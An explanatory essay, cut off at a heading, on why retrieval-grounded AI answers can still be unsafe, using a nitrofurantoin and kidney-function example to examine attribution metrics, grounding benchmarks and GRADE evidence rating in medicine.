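# Why an AI answer grounded in reputable sources can still be unsafe to act on

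## What a grounded answer is and why it is taken to be safe

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. Many AI search tools and medical assistants work this way, usually with citations that show where each claim came from. An answer is grounded when the passages it cites, or the passages the system gave to the model, support every factual claim in it. Developers test for grounding, and readers and companies often take it as a sign that the answer is safe to follow. But an answer about a medicine can match an excellent source and still lead a particular person to take the wrong drug.

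Many people now see such answers when they search for health information. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 queries through Google across seven countries, and 51% of the health queries (excluding Covid) returned an AI-written result. Medicine also has the most developed rules for acting on evidence, so it is a good field for examining how much a citation leaves undecided.

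### From question to cited answer

A language model stores what it learned from its training text in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When it answers from these alone, it may hallucinate, which means making a claim without support in its sources or in fact. Its knowledge also goes stale, because the parameters stay fixed while the world changes. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) proposed to remedy both problems with a second memory made of ordinary text, which people can read and edit. This text was Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words.

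Their system has two parts. The retriever compares the question x with the stored passages and gives each passage z a probability of being relevant, p(z | x). The generator writes an answer y from the question together with a passage, with probability p(y | x, z). The system keeps only the k highest-ranked passages (five or ten in training) and combines them:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the k best passages z

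An answer therefore comes out as probable when the most relevant passages make it probable.

Many later systems are simpler and paste the retrieved text into the model's prompt, next to the question. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, built one on 300 guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in the UK. The guidelines average 9,611 words, so the team first split them by heading into 10,195 chunks. An embedding model turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. The team also built a keyword index, because a search by meaning can miss rare medical terms. The system turns a user's question into a vector too and ranks the chunks by how close their vectors are to it. The language model then receives the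 question and the top-ranked chunks and writes the answer. Over 7,901 test queries, the right chunk ranked first 81% of the time and in the top ten 99.1% of the time.

The wording changes in that writing step, and a condition can drop out. Lewis, Thio and colleagues contrast their design with a chatbot for a London hospital's guidelines, whose developers omitted the step and had the system show only verbatim text. Most developers keep the step because people want an answer, not a page of extracts. They rely on attribution, the link between a claim and the passage offered to support it, to keep the new sentences faithful to the sources.

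The remedy works rather well. In the 2020 experiments, human judges compared 452 pairs of texts and found the retrieval system more factual than a model without retrieval in 42.7% of cases, and less factual in 7.1%. To test for stale knowledge, the team asked the system who held 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. It named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly when it used the 2018 Wikipedia, but only 4% when it used the 2016 version, so swapping the documents updated the answers without retraining. In the NICE system, retrieval raised one model's faithfulness by 64.7 percentage points to 99.5%. Faithfulness here means agreement between an answer and its source text, whether or not that text is true. Some hallucination survives, partly because models can keep relying on memorized facts even when retrieved text contradicts them, as Crespin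 (2026) points out in *KARLA*.

Closing that last gap might not make the answers safe. Lewis, Thio and colleagues come close to saying it would when they conclude that RAG is an "effective, reliable, and scalable approach" for healthcare. But when seven subject experts reviewed the answers, on average each marked 3.0 answers from the model that had scored 99.5%, and 1.0 from a second model, as unsafe. These averages do not show whether the unsafe answers were faithful, but they make it hard to treat 99.5% as a measure of safety.

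### The nitrofurantoin example

An answer can be faithful to its source and still be unsafe. For example, NICE lists two first-choice antibiotics for a lower urinary tract infection (a common infection of the bladder) in women who are not pregnant. One is nitrofurantoin, 100 mg in modified-release form twice a day for three days. The other is trimethoprim, if the risk of bacterial resistance is low. NICE adds in brackets that nitrofurantoin requires an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) of 45 ml per minute or more. The eGFR is how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute, usually estimated from a blood test, and it tends to fall with age.

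The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, explained the limit in *Nitrofurantoin now contraindicated in most patients with an estimated glomerular filtration rate* (2014). The drug treats bladder infections because the kidneys pass it into the urine. Weak kidneys pass less of it, so the drug may work less well or fail, and side effects become more likely. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service also warns of peripheral neuropathy, a form of nerve damage. UK guidance allows one exception for patients with an eGFR of 30 to 44, who may be given a short course with caution against suspected or proven multidrug-resistant bacteria if the benefit outweighs the risk. New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe (2020), sets a stricter limit of 60.

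A woman of 82 with an eGFR of 25 might ask an AI assistant which antibiotic doctors recommend for a bladder infection. It replies that NICE lists nitrofurantoin as a first choice for women, gives the correct dose and links to the NICE page, but leaves out the condition about kidney function. She could end up taking the drug if she has tablets left over from an earlier infection, or if a hurried prescriber relies on the same reply. Her kidney function is below the UK and New Zealand limits and below the range covered by the exception. If she takes the drug, too little of it may reach her bladder, and the infection may continue while she believes she is treating it. The same NICE table lists pivmecillinam and fosfomycin for cases where a first choice is unsuitable, and refers prescribers to the British National Formulary, the standard UK reference on medicines, for dosing in people with kidney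 impairment.

### Grounded, true, applicable, safe to act on

People often confuse four properties of an answer, and separating them makes the woman's case easier to analyze. An answer is grounded if the text it draws on supports it. It is true if what it says about the world is correct. It is applicable if its findings hold for the particular person and circumstances in question. It is safe to act on if following it, as this person is likely to understand it, is not expected to leave them worse off than the reasonable alternatives would.

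Each can occur without the others. A system that uses a 2016 copy of Wikipedia to answer who was president in 2018 will name the wrong person, even though its source fully supports the answer. An answer can also be true but ungrounded. Lewis, Perez and colleagues found that on one set of questions their system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, presumably from what the model had memorized. The habit of treating truth and grounding as the same thing goes back to their paper, which told human judges to define factuality as whether trusted external sources could corroborate a statement.

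The reply about nitrofurantoin is grounded and accurately reports what NICE lists, but it does not apply to a woman with an eGFR of 25. Even an answer that does apply can be unsafe. NICE lets doctors give some women with a bladder infection a back-up prescription, to use only if symptoms worsen or do not start to improve within 48 hours. One of these women might read that NICE does not consider an antibiotic necessary straight away. This is true and applies to her, but if nobody tells her when to use the prescription, she may wait too long.

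### The five premises between grounding and safety

Anyone who concludes that an answer is safe because it is grounded relies on five premises, usually without stating them:

1. The cited passage contains the claim that the answer makes.
2. The claim is well established.
3. The claim applies to this person.
4. The answer omits nothing that would change the decision, and the reader understands it rightly.
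5. Acting on it is better than the alternatives.

Tests of source support examine only premise 1. They compare an answer with a text, and neither contains the woman's blood results, how she is likely to read the reply, or the other treatments open to her. Whether a claim is well established depends on the whole body of research behind it, which medicine rates separately using a method called GRADE. On applicability, NICE tells practitioners that its guideline does not override their responsibility to decide according to the individual's circumstances.

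In the woman's case, the claim is in the source and rests on careful guidance, but it does not apply to her. The reply omits the one fact that would have shown this, and better options exist. A strict reader could object that the source never supported the reply, since NICE recommends nitrofurantoin only with the condition attached. That objection would be fair if the reply told her to take the drug, but it is weaker if the reply only reports, correctly, which drug NICE lists and at what dose. Whether a test catches the omission depends on how strictly its designers define support.

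A grounded but harmful answer, then, is one that meets two conditions:

- The passages it cites, or the passages the system gave to the model, support every factual claim in it.
- Following it, as this person is likely to understand it, is expected to leave them worse off than the reasonable alternatives.

Under this definition, whether an answer is harmful depends on who follows it. The same reply would be unobjectionable for a woman of 30 with healthy kidneys and an ordinary infection, so nobody can tell whether an answer is safe from its text alone. Harm also depends on what one should expect given the facts of the case, including facts the person never typed. Even if the woman took the tablets and recovered, the answer would still have been a bad one to follow. The definition does not assign blame. An assistant that could not have known her eGFR may be less at fault than one with access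 to her records, but she runs the same risk in both cases. The definition excludes false statements that no source supports, however dangerous they are, because a test of source support can in principle catch them.

### Why people treat a citation as a sign of safety

Companies offer their sources as reassurance. When The Guardian reported on harmful health answers in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, a Google spokesperson replied that they linked "to well-known, reputable sources" and recommended seeking expert advice. Some of those answers were wrong, so they are poor examples of harm from grounded answers. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* recounts a case closer to the nitrofurantoin reply, in which experts objected to lists of normal ranges for liver blood tests that did not account for age, sex or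 ethnicity and could falsely reassure someone with serious disease. Health charities now ask for more than good sources, and the open letter that Liver UK (2026) signed calls for both AI health information based on trusted UK sources and monitoring of its effect on patient safety.

References reassure doctors too. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (Super, Bawa and Asan, 2026) reports interviews with 15 primary care physicians, eight in the Netherlands and seven in the United States, all of whom had used language models in their practice. The researchers write that checking the references assured doctors of the quality of the output and gave them "a sense of security". A Dutch general practitioner with 31 years' experience said he used Perplexity, an AI search engine, because it shows its sources, and that he becomes suspicious of an answer if it cites a site he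 considers unreliable.

That is a sensible habit, but a site's reputation bears only on whether a claim is well established. The doctor still has to consider whether it applies to the particular patient, including how well their kidneys work. Some interviewees tested answers against their own knowledge, and Dutch physicians had learned to ask explicitly for Dutch standards because the models tended toward American ones. A patient alone at home may not know that an answer needs these checks. The sample was small, most of the American doctors came through the researchers' own network, and a third of all interviewees had IT roles or specialist IT knowledge, so the interviews show how some doctors reason but not how many reason that way.

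Experiments with the public support this. In Li and Aral's study of 4,927 US adults, reference links in AI search results raised trust by about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. In *Search Arena* (2025), which collected users' preferences between AI answers, irrelevant citations were associated with almost the same gain in preference as citations that supported the claim beside them (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Specialists seem to judge citations more critically. The researchers who judged answers for *SciArena* (2025) preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues found that expert judges favored a wider spread of sources but fewer citations overall.

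It is reasonable to give a cited answer more credit because someone can check it. The reader can open the page, see who wrote it and read what surrounds the sentence, instead of relying only on the model's fluency. Checking would work for nitrofurantoin, because NICE's table puts the condition on kidney function right beside the drug's name. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that checking works. In the study, 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and got answers with no citations, relevant ones or random ones. Citations raised trust even when they were random. But when participants looked at the random ones, their trust averaged 7.55 out of 10, no higher than the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Part of this may be because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it.

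Participants checked just under 10% of the answers that had citations (193 of 1,976), and a check meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. Opening the page and reading the table takes much more effort, and the 82-year-old woman would still need to know her own eGFR. That number comes from a blood test, not from any page an assistant could cite. The MHRA advises prescribers to consider checking kidney function when they choose nitrofurantoin, especially for elderly patients.

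## How evaluations decide that a source supports an answer

Few readers open the pages that an assistant cites, so developers and researchers check the citations for them. They need a definition of support that covers answers which reword a source, combine several passages or leave a step of reasoning to the reader.

### "According to P, s"

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) proposed a definition, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), that later benchmarks have adopted. The system must supply a set of passages P with its statement s. The statement is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s", reading s as of a particular time.

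A source can support a statement it doesn't make explicitly, because the hearer may do some reasoning. Suppose a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The paragraph supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although it never mentions his age. In a conversation, the system might write only "he was 25 years old", which nobody could check on its own. The evaluator therefore uses the sentence's meaning in context, which here is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out.

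Human raters apply the definition in two stages. They first decide whether they can understand everything in the answer, given the conversation so far. If they cannot, the answer fails. Otherwise, they decide whether the source fully supports all the information in the answer. A system's AIS score is the share of its answers that pass both stages.

The generic hearer is an idealization, and Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real raters differ in what they know and in how strictly they apply the test. In one of their examples, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement to be checked is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the statement a rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that it refers to the theatrical editions. Whether the reply about nitrofurantoin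 would pass also depends on how strict the rater is.

Rashkin and colleagues explicitly exclude source quality from their definition of AIS. They treat the source as a reference and leave it to the system to select trustworthy ones. They also don't judge whether a statement is factual, which they say would require a measure of source quality alongside AIS. Another assumption matters just as much for medical advice. They model two generic speakers who exchange text and have no prior information about each other, so apart from the words themselves, only the time affects what a sentence means. They add that more complex settings may need a richer notion of context, which surely includes a question from an 82-year-old woman with an eGFR of 25.

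The body of the AIS paper presents AIS as a precondition, or as one measure to use together with others. Someone who reads only the abstract might take AIS for a safety test, because the abstract opens with the need to ensure "the safety and reliability" of generated text.

### From raters to formulas

Rating by hand is slow, and most automated versions follow the same pattern. A language model splits the answer into short statements that each make one claim. A model then judges whether the passages entail each statement, meaning that anyone who accepted the passages would have to accept the statement too. The program averages these judgments.

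RAGAS, a toolkit that Es and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a prompted language model for both the splitting and the judging. It defines faithfulness as

faithfulness = |V| / |S|

where S is the set of statements in the answer and V is the subset that the retrieved passages support. The formula ignores whether the answer cites the right passage, or any passage at all.

ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues presented in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), scores the citations themselves. For an answer with n statements and m citations,

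citation recall = (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n

citation precision = (p₁ + … + pₘ) / m

Each statement gets a score r, which is 1 if the statement has at least one citation and the cited passages together entail it. Each citation gets a score p, which is 1 if its statement has r = 1 and the citation is not superfluous. Otherwise, the scores are 0. A citation is superfluous if its passage cannot support the statement alone and the statement's other citations still support it without that passage.

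An invented answer about bladder infections shows how the three scores can differ. Passage A is the NICE table of antibiotics. Passage B is a page about symptoms that mentions no drugs.

| Statement in the answer | Cites | Do A and B support it? | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE lists nitrofurantoin as a first choice for women who are not pregnant. | A | Yes | 1 |
| The dose is 100 mg in modified-release form twice a day for three days. | A, B | Yes | 1 |
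| Trimethoprim is the other first choice if the risk of resistance is low. | nothing | Yes | 0 |
| Nitrofurantoin rarely causes side effects. | nothing | No | 0 |

The passages support three of the four statements, so faithfulness is 3/4 = 0.75. Only two statements have citations that support them, so citation recall is 2/4 = 0.50. Of the three citations, the one to B is unnecessary, so citation precision is 2/3, or about 0.67.

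If a developer deletes the claim about side effects, cites A for trimethoprim and drops the citation to B, all three scores rise to 1. Adding that nitrofurantoin requires an eGFR of at least 45, again citing A, would leave the scores at 1. The formulas count only the statements an answer makes, so an answer that omits this warning and could harm the 82-year-old woman scores the same as one that includes it.

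Splitting an answer into separate statements can also make an omission harder to catch. Someone reading the whole reply next to the NICE table may notice that something is missing, but a judge that receives one short statement at a time may be less likely to, because "NICE lists nitrofurantoin as a first choice" matches the table well enough.

The score also depends on how the program combines its verdicts on individual statements. The share of statements with support looks much better than the share of answers in which every statement has support. If 95% of statements have support and the errors fall independently, an answer with seven statements is fully supported with probability 0.95⁷, or about 70%. A developer can truthfully report either figure for the same system, but the stricter one is more useful to somebody about to act on an answer, since a single wrong dose can cause harm.

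### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses the stricter rule. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 1,719 examples written by people. Of these, 860 are public and 859 are private, so that developers cannot train on the whole test. Each example has a document or a set of reviews from the web, a request about it, and an instruction to answer from that text alone. The documents come from fields such as finance, technology, retail, medicine and law, and average 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a maximum of 32,000. According to Google DeepMind (2024), 31.6% of the tasks are fact finding and 29.7% are finding and summarizing.

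The writers had instructions to avoid requests that need expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning, so the medical examples do not test medical judgment. The model must also answer without outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document. This makes sense for a test of one skill, but if a document left out the limit on kidney function and a model supplied it from memory, a judge could mark the response down for an ungrounded claim.

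Language models judge the responses. A response passes only if the provided text supports every claim that needs support. Jacovi and colleagues averaged the scores of three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) because models tend to rate their own outputs higher, by an average of 3.23% in this test.

A model could do well on such a test by giving answers that contain little information. Asked for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, it might answer that wind is clean and renewable but has some challenges, and a long report on the subject would fully support that answer. The benchmark therefore has an eligibility phase, in which the judges decide whether the response addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate, even if the source supports everything in it. In the first version, all three judges had to agree to rule a response ineligible,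 and these rulings lowered the models' final scores by 1% to 5%.

Eligibility is a weak guard against omissions because the judges see the request but not the document, so they cannot detect which of the document's warnings the response left out. Jacovi and colleagues chose this setup after finding that showing the judges both worked less well. Even with the better prompt, the three judges matched human labels only 67% to 70% of the time on 450 test cases.

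*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the second version, released in December 2025. This version keeps the same examples but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges, with a revised prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score, 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) followed, then Claude 4.5 Opus (62.1%). Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5. The best score in the first version was 83.6%, but scores from the two versions can't be compared because the judges changed. All these models have successors by now, so the scores are better evidence of how hard the test is than of what current systems can do.

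These evaluations also depend on judge models that make many mistakes. The team compared the new judges with human raters on 320 responses, and the published precision and recall figures imply that the humans had found 68 of them ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of those 68, and GPT-5 passed 22. GPT-5 also failed more of the 252 responses that humans had found grounded, 69 against Gemini's 42. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the humans 79% of the time, more often than either model did. The team therefore chose its judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses. Averaged over many responses, the judges' scores may still rank models usefully, but a pass from one of these judges is weak evidence that any single answer is grounded.

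The same suite has a more direct test for omissions. For questions about images, human annotators list the essential facts a good response needs, and Cheng and colleagues count a response as accurate only if it covers those facts and contradicts nothing. Such a list could include a limit on kidney function. In practice, the judge's threshold for coverage is half the essential facts, so a response could pass without the one fact that matters most to a particular reader.

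### Checking medical answers claim by claim

FACTS Grounding gives the model its document, but an assistant that searches the web has to find its own sources, so its citations can fail in more ways. Wu and colleagues studied this in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). They asked seven models 800 medical questions and requested sources with the answers. Their pipeline, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into statements, downloads the cited pages and has a language model judge whether those pages support each statement. It examined about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Its verdicts agreed with a panel of doctors about 88% of the time.

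Between 50% and 90% of the responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, a 2024 system, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses contained at least one. If unsupported statements were spread randomly across answers, only about a third of answers with three statements would be fully supported, and fewer of the longer ones. The unsupported statements therefore seem to be concentrated in some answers while many others have none, and a reader cannot easily tell which kind they are reading.

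More recent work points to much lower error rates when the system draws on a small, curated library. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on cancer guidelines, again using a version of GPT-4o. The system writes an answer, splits it into claims (a median of seven) and retrieves new guideline passages for each one. It marks each claim true or false, rewrites the false ones and checks again, up to three times. Across four sets of questions, human evaluators classed 0% to 2% of the content as hallucinated and 1% to 5% as otherwise inaccurate. This measure differs from SourceCheckup's, since a statement can be correct even if the page it cites does not support it, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the choice of documents matters a great deal.

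Their checker was much worse at finding the errors that remained. It caught 78% of the false claims on the questions the team had used to tune it, but only 46% to 52% on the other three sets. Its overall accuracy looks better because nearly all the claims were true and it rarely flagged a true claim as false. The corrections did help with the hardest material, 40 real cases from a hospital's tumor board (a meeting of specialists who plan cancer treatment), where half of the answers improved and 7.5% got worse.

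Vladika and colleagues let the checker use the question as a source so that it would not mark facts about the patient as false merely because no guideline mentions them. The checker can therefore confirm that an answer repeats the patient's details correctly. This does not show that the treatment suits those details, and the checker cannot account for facts the patient left out. In a separate comparison of models, the team scored faithfulness to the context, completeness and medical harmfulness on different scales, which suggests that doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the others.

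### Whether the model used the source it cites

All of these tests compare a finished text with a source, so they cannot show how the model arrived at the text. The model may have taken a claim from the passage, or it may have recalled the claim from training and then attached a passage that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful only if the model relied on the source in making it. Elsewhere in this discussion, faithfulness means agreement with the source text, so the term used here for reliance on the source is citation faithfulness. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations lacked citation faithfulness.

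Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the internal mechanism behind citation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They asked it simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of similar structure. They told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

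The researchers then copied internal activations, the numbers that a model computes on its way to an answer, from one run into the other. They watched how much this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence with a period. If D stands for that preference, the effect of a copied component is

score = (D patched − D irrelevant) / (D relevant − D irrelevant)

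A score of 0 means copying the component into the run with the irrelevant document changed nothing, and a score of 1 means copying it fully restored the behavior of the run with the relevant document.

Many components together determined whether the model cited a source, and the behavior was easy to disrupt and hard to induce. In an important early step, the model marked "Uganda" in the question as a name that had also appeared in the document, and this mark influenced the later decision to cite. The model's internal state at the answer word was not among the most decisive influences, though one would expect the strongest link there if the citation reflected use of the document. The citation may therefore come from a process that runs alongside the writing of the answer. By amplifying the components they had found, the researchers could make the model add more than 90% of the citations it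 had missed, with almost no effect on the answers.

Van Dort and Heuss caution that they studied one model with eight billion parameters, mostly with a single document, and that larger models may well behave differently. They did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not show directly that the two processes are separate. On questions that need several documents, amplification raised the share of answers citing exactly the right ones from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

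If a cited page supports a claim, a reader can check the claim there whether or not the model read the page. But a model that answers from memory will not reliably follow a later correction to the guideline, which retrieval is supposed to make possible. A model that cites a page because two names match may also cite one about the right drug for something the page does not cover. Even when a model draws directly on its source, the answer can be unsafe, because the model can use the NICE table and still leave out the condition.

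### What evaluations of health systems measure

Most published evaluations of medical RAG systems do not make these distinctions. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of such systems that appeared between January 2024 and May 2026. Only 41 (26%) tested whether the retrieved evidence supported the answers. Twenty-two did so at the level of single claims, sentences or citations, and 12 checked whether the cited sources were correct. Nine examined how the system handled conflicting evidence. A typical study reported how well the final answers scored on a task, which does not show whether a good result came from the retrieved documents or from the model's training.

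Zhao and colleagues found that studies used the terms grounding, faithfulness, citation correctness and hallucination with overlapping meanings, and that rubrics for hallucination could mix unsupported claims with factual errors, omissions and misplaced certainty. Two systems with low reported hallucination rates may therefore have passed quite different tests. Of the 94 studies that used human evaluators, only 26 reported how well those people agreed with one another. Of the 41 that used language models as judges, only 15 described any measure against the judge's biases. The review counted what studies reported and did not grade their quality, so some teams may have done more than they wrote down.

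Almost nine in ten studies (140) tested their systems only offline, on fixed questions or simulated cases. Two were prospective clinical studies, and three followed a system in real use. An offline test can show that an answer matches a guideline, but not what a patient or a hurried doctor does after reading it.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that grounded or accurate responses can still be unsafe, for example by leaving out warnings, sounding too certain or ignoring facts about the patient. Yet only 45 of the 157 studies included any formal measure of safety. In about half of those, experts or language models gave a general rating for safety or harm. Six mainly measured safety by hallucination, factual errors or mismatch with the evidence, which comes close to assuming that a well-supported answer is safe. Ten of the 157 studies mainly measured specific clinical dangers, such as a drug that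 the patient should not take or a failure to recognize an urgent case. Such a check could catch the reply about nitrofurantoin if the test case included the woman's eGFR.

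## How medicine rates evidence and turns it into a recommendation

Like an AI assistant, a doctor can quote a study correctly and still give bad advice, because the study may be biased or the treatment's benefit may be too small to justify the side effects. Many guideline organizations, including NICE, now use the GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) method, which the international GRADE Working Group began developing in 2000. The group's *What is GRADE?* describes the method as the standard in guideline development.

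In GRADE, reviewers first rate how certain the evidence is about each effect of a treatment, and a guideline panel then decides whether to recommend the treatment. Guyatt (2025) explains in *Why Core GRADE is needed* that over 20 years the guidance on these steps spread across many papers and some of it went out of date. Guyatt and other methodologists therefore set out the essentials in Core GRADE, a 2025 series of seven BMJ articles.

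### Putting the question and collecting the evidence

Reviewers begin by specifying the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO) in their question. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) gives guidance on how to do this. For example, in people who catch pneumonia outside hospital (population), do anti-inflammatory drugs called corticosteroids (intervention) prevent more deaths (outcome) than treatment without them (comparison)? "Are steroids good for pneumonia?" is too vague for a study to answer because it doesn't specify a comparison or an outcome.

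The reviewers then gather the relevant studies in a systematic review and, where they can, use meta-analysis to combine the results into one estimate. They rate the whole body of evidence rather than individual papers, and they rate each outcome separately because the same trials can be reliable on one outcome and unreliable on another. For example, if the people who record results know which patients received the drug, that knowledge can hardly change how many deaths they count, but it may change how they judge a patient's pain.

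Certainty of evidence is how confident one can be that the true effect is close to the estimated one. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes this more precise by having reviewers rate their confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold, or within a certain range. The threshold is either zero effect or the minimal important difference (MID), the smallest change in an outcome that patients perceive as important.

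### The four levels

Certainty can be high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Non-randomized studies start at low because people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't, for instance in prior health, and statistical adjustment may not remove all such differences.

Reviewers can lower the rating, by one level or sometimes more, for five reasons:

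- Risk of bias. Flaws in the studies may push their results systematically away from the truth.
- Imprecision. The data are too sparse to rule out an effect on the other side of the threshold.
- Inconsistency. The studies' results differ and the reviewers cannot explain why.
- Indirectness. The studies answered a somewhat different question, as Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Core GRADE 5*.
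- Publication bias. Studies with disappointing results may never have appeared in print.

Applying these reasons takes judgment about how the studies fit together. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of whether corticosteroids shorten hospital stays for pneumonia. Six trials at high risk of bias, with 359 patients, suggested that the drugs shorten a stay by 4.4 days, while three trials at low risk, with 1,288 patients, suggested 1.0 day. The reviewers used only the three better trials and did not lower their rating of the evidence because of bias. An AI answer that took its figure from the weaker trials could match its source exactly and still overstate the likely benefit more than fourfold.

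Checking a cited page cannot reveal publication bias, because the missing studies were never published. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Someone reading only the published versions would therefore have found that 48 of 51 trials favored the drugs, when the FDA had judged only about half of the 74 positive. Reviewers usually cannot compare journals with a regulator's files, so they look for warning signs, such as a set of small trials that all have industry funding.

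Reviewers can also raise the rating of non-randomized studies if they have not already lowered it. One reason to raise it is a large effect, which hidden differences between groups are unlikely to explain. The relative risk is the risk with the treatment or exposure divided by the risk without it. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can justify raising the rating by one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can justify raising it by two. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which would raise the evidence from low to moderate.

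Another reason for rating up is a dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment brings more of the effect. Such a gradient can mislead, as it did in early studies that found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee. Heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause. *What is GRADE?*, from BMJ Best Practice, also lists rating up when any remaining differences between the groups would have made the effect look smaller than it is. Core GRADE omits this reason.

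Each level has its own wording. Pacheco, Rêgo and colleagues (2026) used these forms in *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of 102 systematic reviews:

| Certainty | Wording | Which studies start here |
|---|---|---|
| High | The treatment reduces the risk. | Randomized trials |
| Moderate | The treatment probably reduces the risk. | |
| Low | The treatment may reduce the risk. | Non-randomized studies |
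| Very low | The effects of the treatment are very uncertain. | |

"May" is thus a technical term, and a language model that rewrites "may reduce" as "reduces" raises the stated certainty by two levels. Pacheco and colleagues found no high-certainty evidence for any condition they covered, and only low- to moderate-certainty evidence of benefit for several, including chronic non-cancer pain and multiple sclerosis. An assistant that told a patient "cannabis reduces chronic pain" would therefore claim more than the evidence supports, even if it cited a single trial with a positive result.

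### Rating one outcome

The pneumonia question shows how a rating comes about. A meta-analysis of randomized trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with corticosteroids. The 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies, ran from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the reviewers have no concerns about bias, inconsistency, indirectness or missing studies, the rating depends only on whether this interval crosses their threshold:

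| Claim that the reviewers rate | Threshold (fewer deaths per 1,000) | Does the interval cross it? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corticosteroids prevent deaths. | 0 | No | High |
| Corticosteroids prevent an important number of deaths. | 5 | No | High |
| Corticosteroids prevent an important number of deaths. | 10 | Yes | Moderate |

Every row uses the same trials and the same estimate. With an MID of 10, the reviewers lower the certainty rating because the true reduction could be as small as 6. They would then write that corticosteroids probably reduce deaths by an important amount. A certainty rating therefore applies to a particular claim about the evidence, and rewording the claim can change the rating.

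Guyatt and colleagues contrast this with a review of lower and standard doses of corticosteroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 with the lower dose, which looks similar, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Because the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, they would lower the rating by two levels and say only that the lower dose may reduce deaths. An answer that reported "21 fewer deaths per 1,000" with a link to the review would be grounded, but the reader would not learn that the lower dose might increase deaths.

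Even a narrow interval can rest on too little data. Very large effects in early trials are often not confirmed when others repeat the trials, so when the relative reduction in risk exceeds 30% or 40%, reviewers check whether the studies together have as many patients as one well-planned trial would need to detect a modest reduction of 20% or 25%. If 10% of untreated patients have the outcome, a trial needs about 2,000 patients in each group to detect a 25% reduction, by the usual calculation. If the studies have fewer patients than needed, reviewers lower the rating even though the interval does not cross the threshold.

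### From certainty to a recommendation

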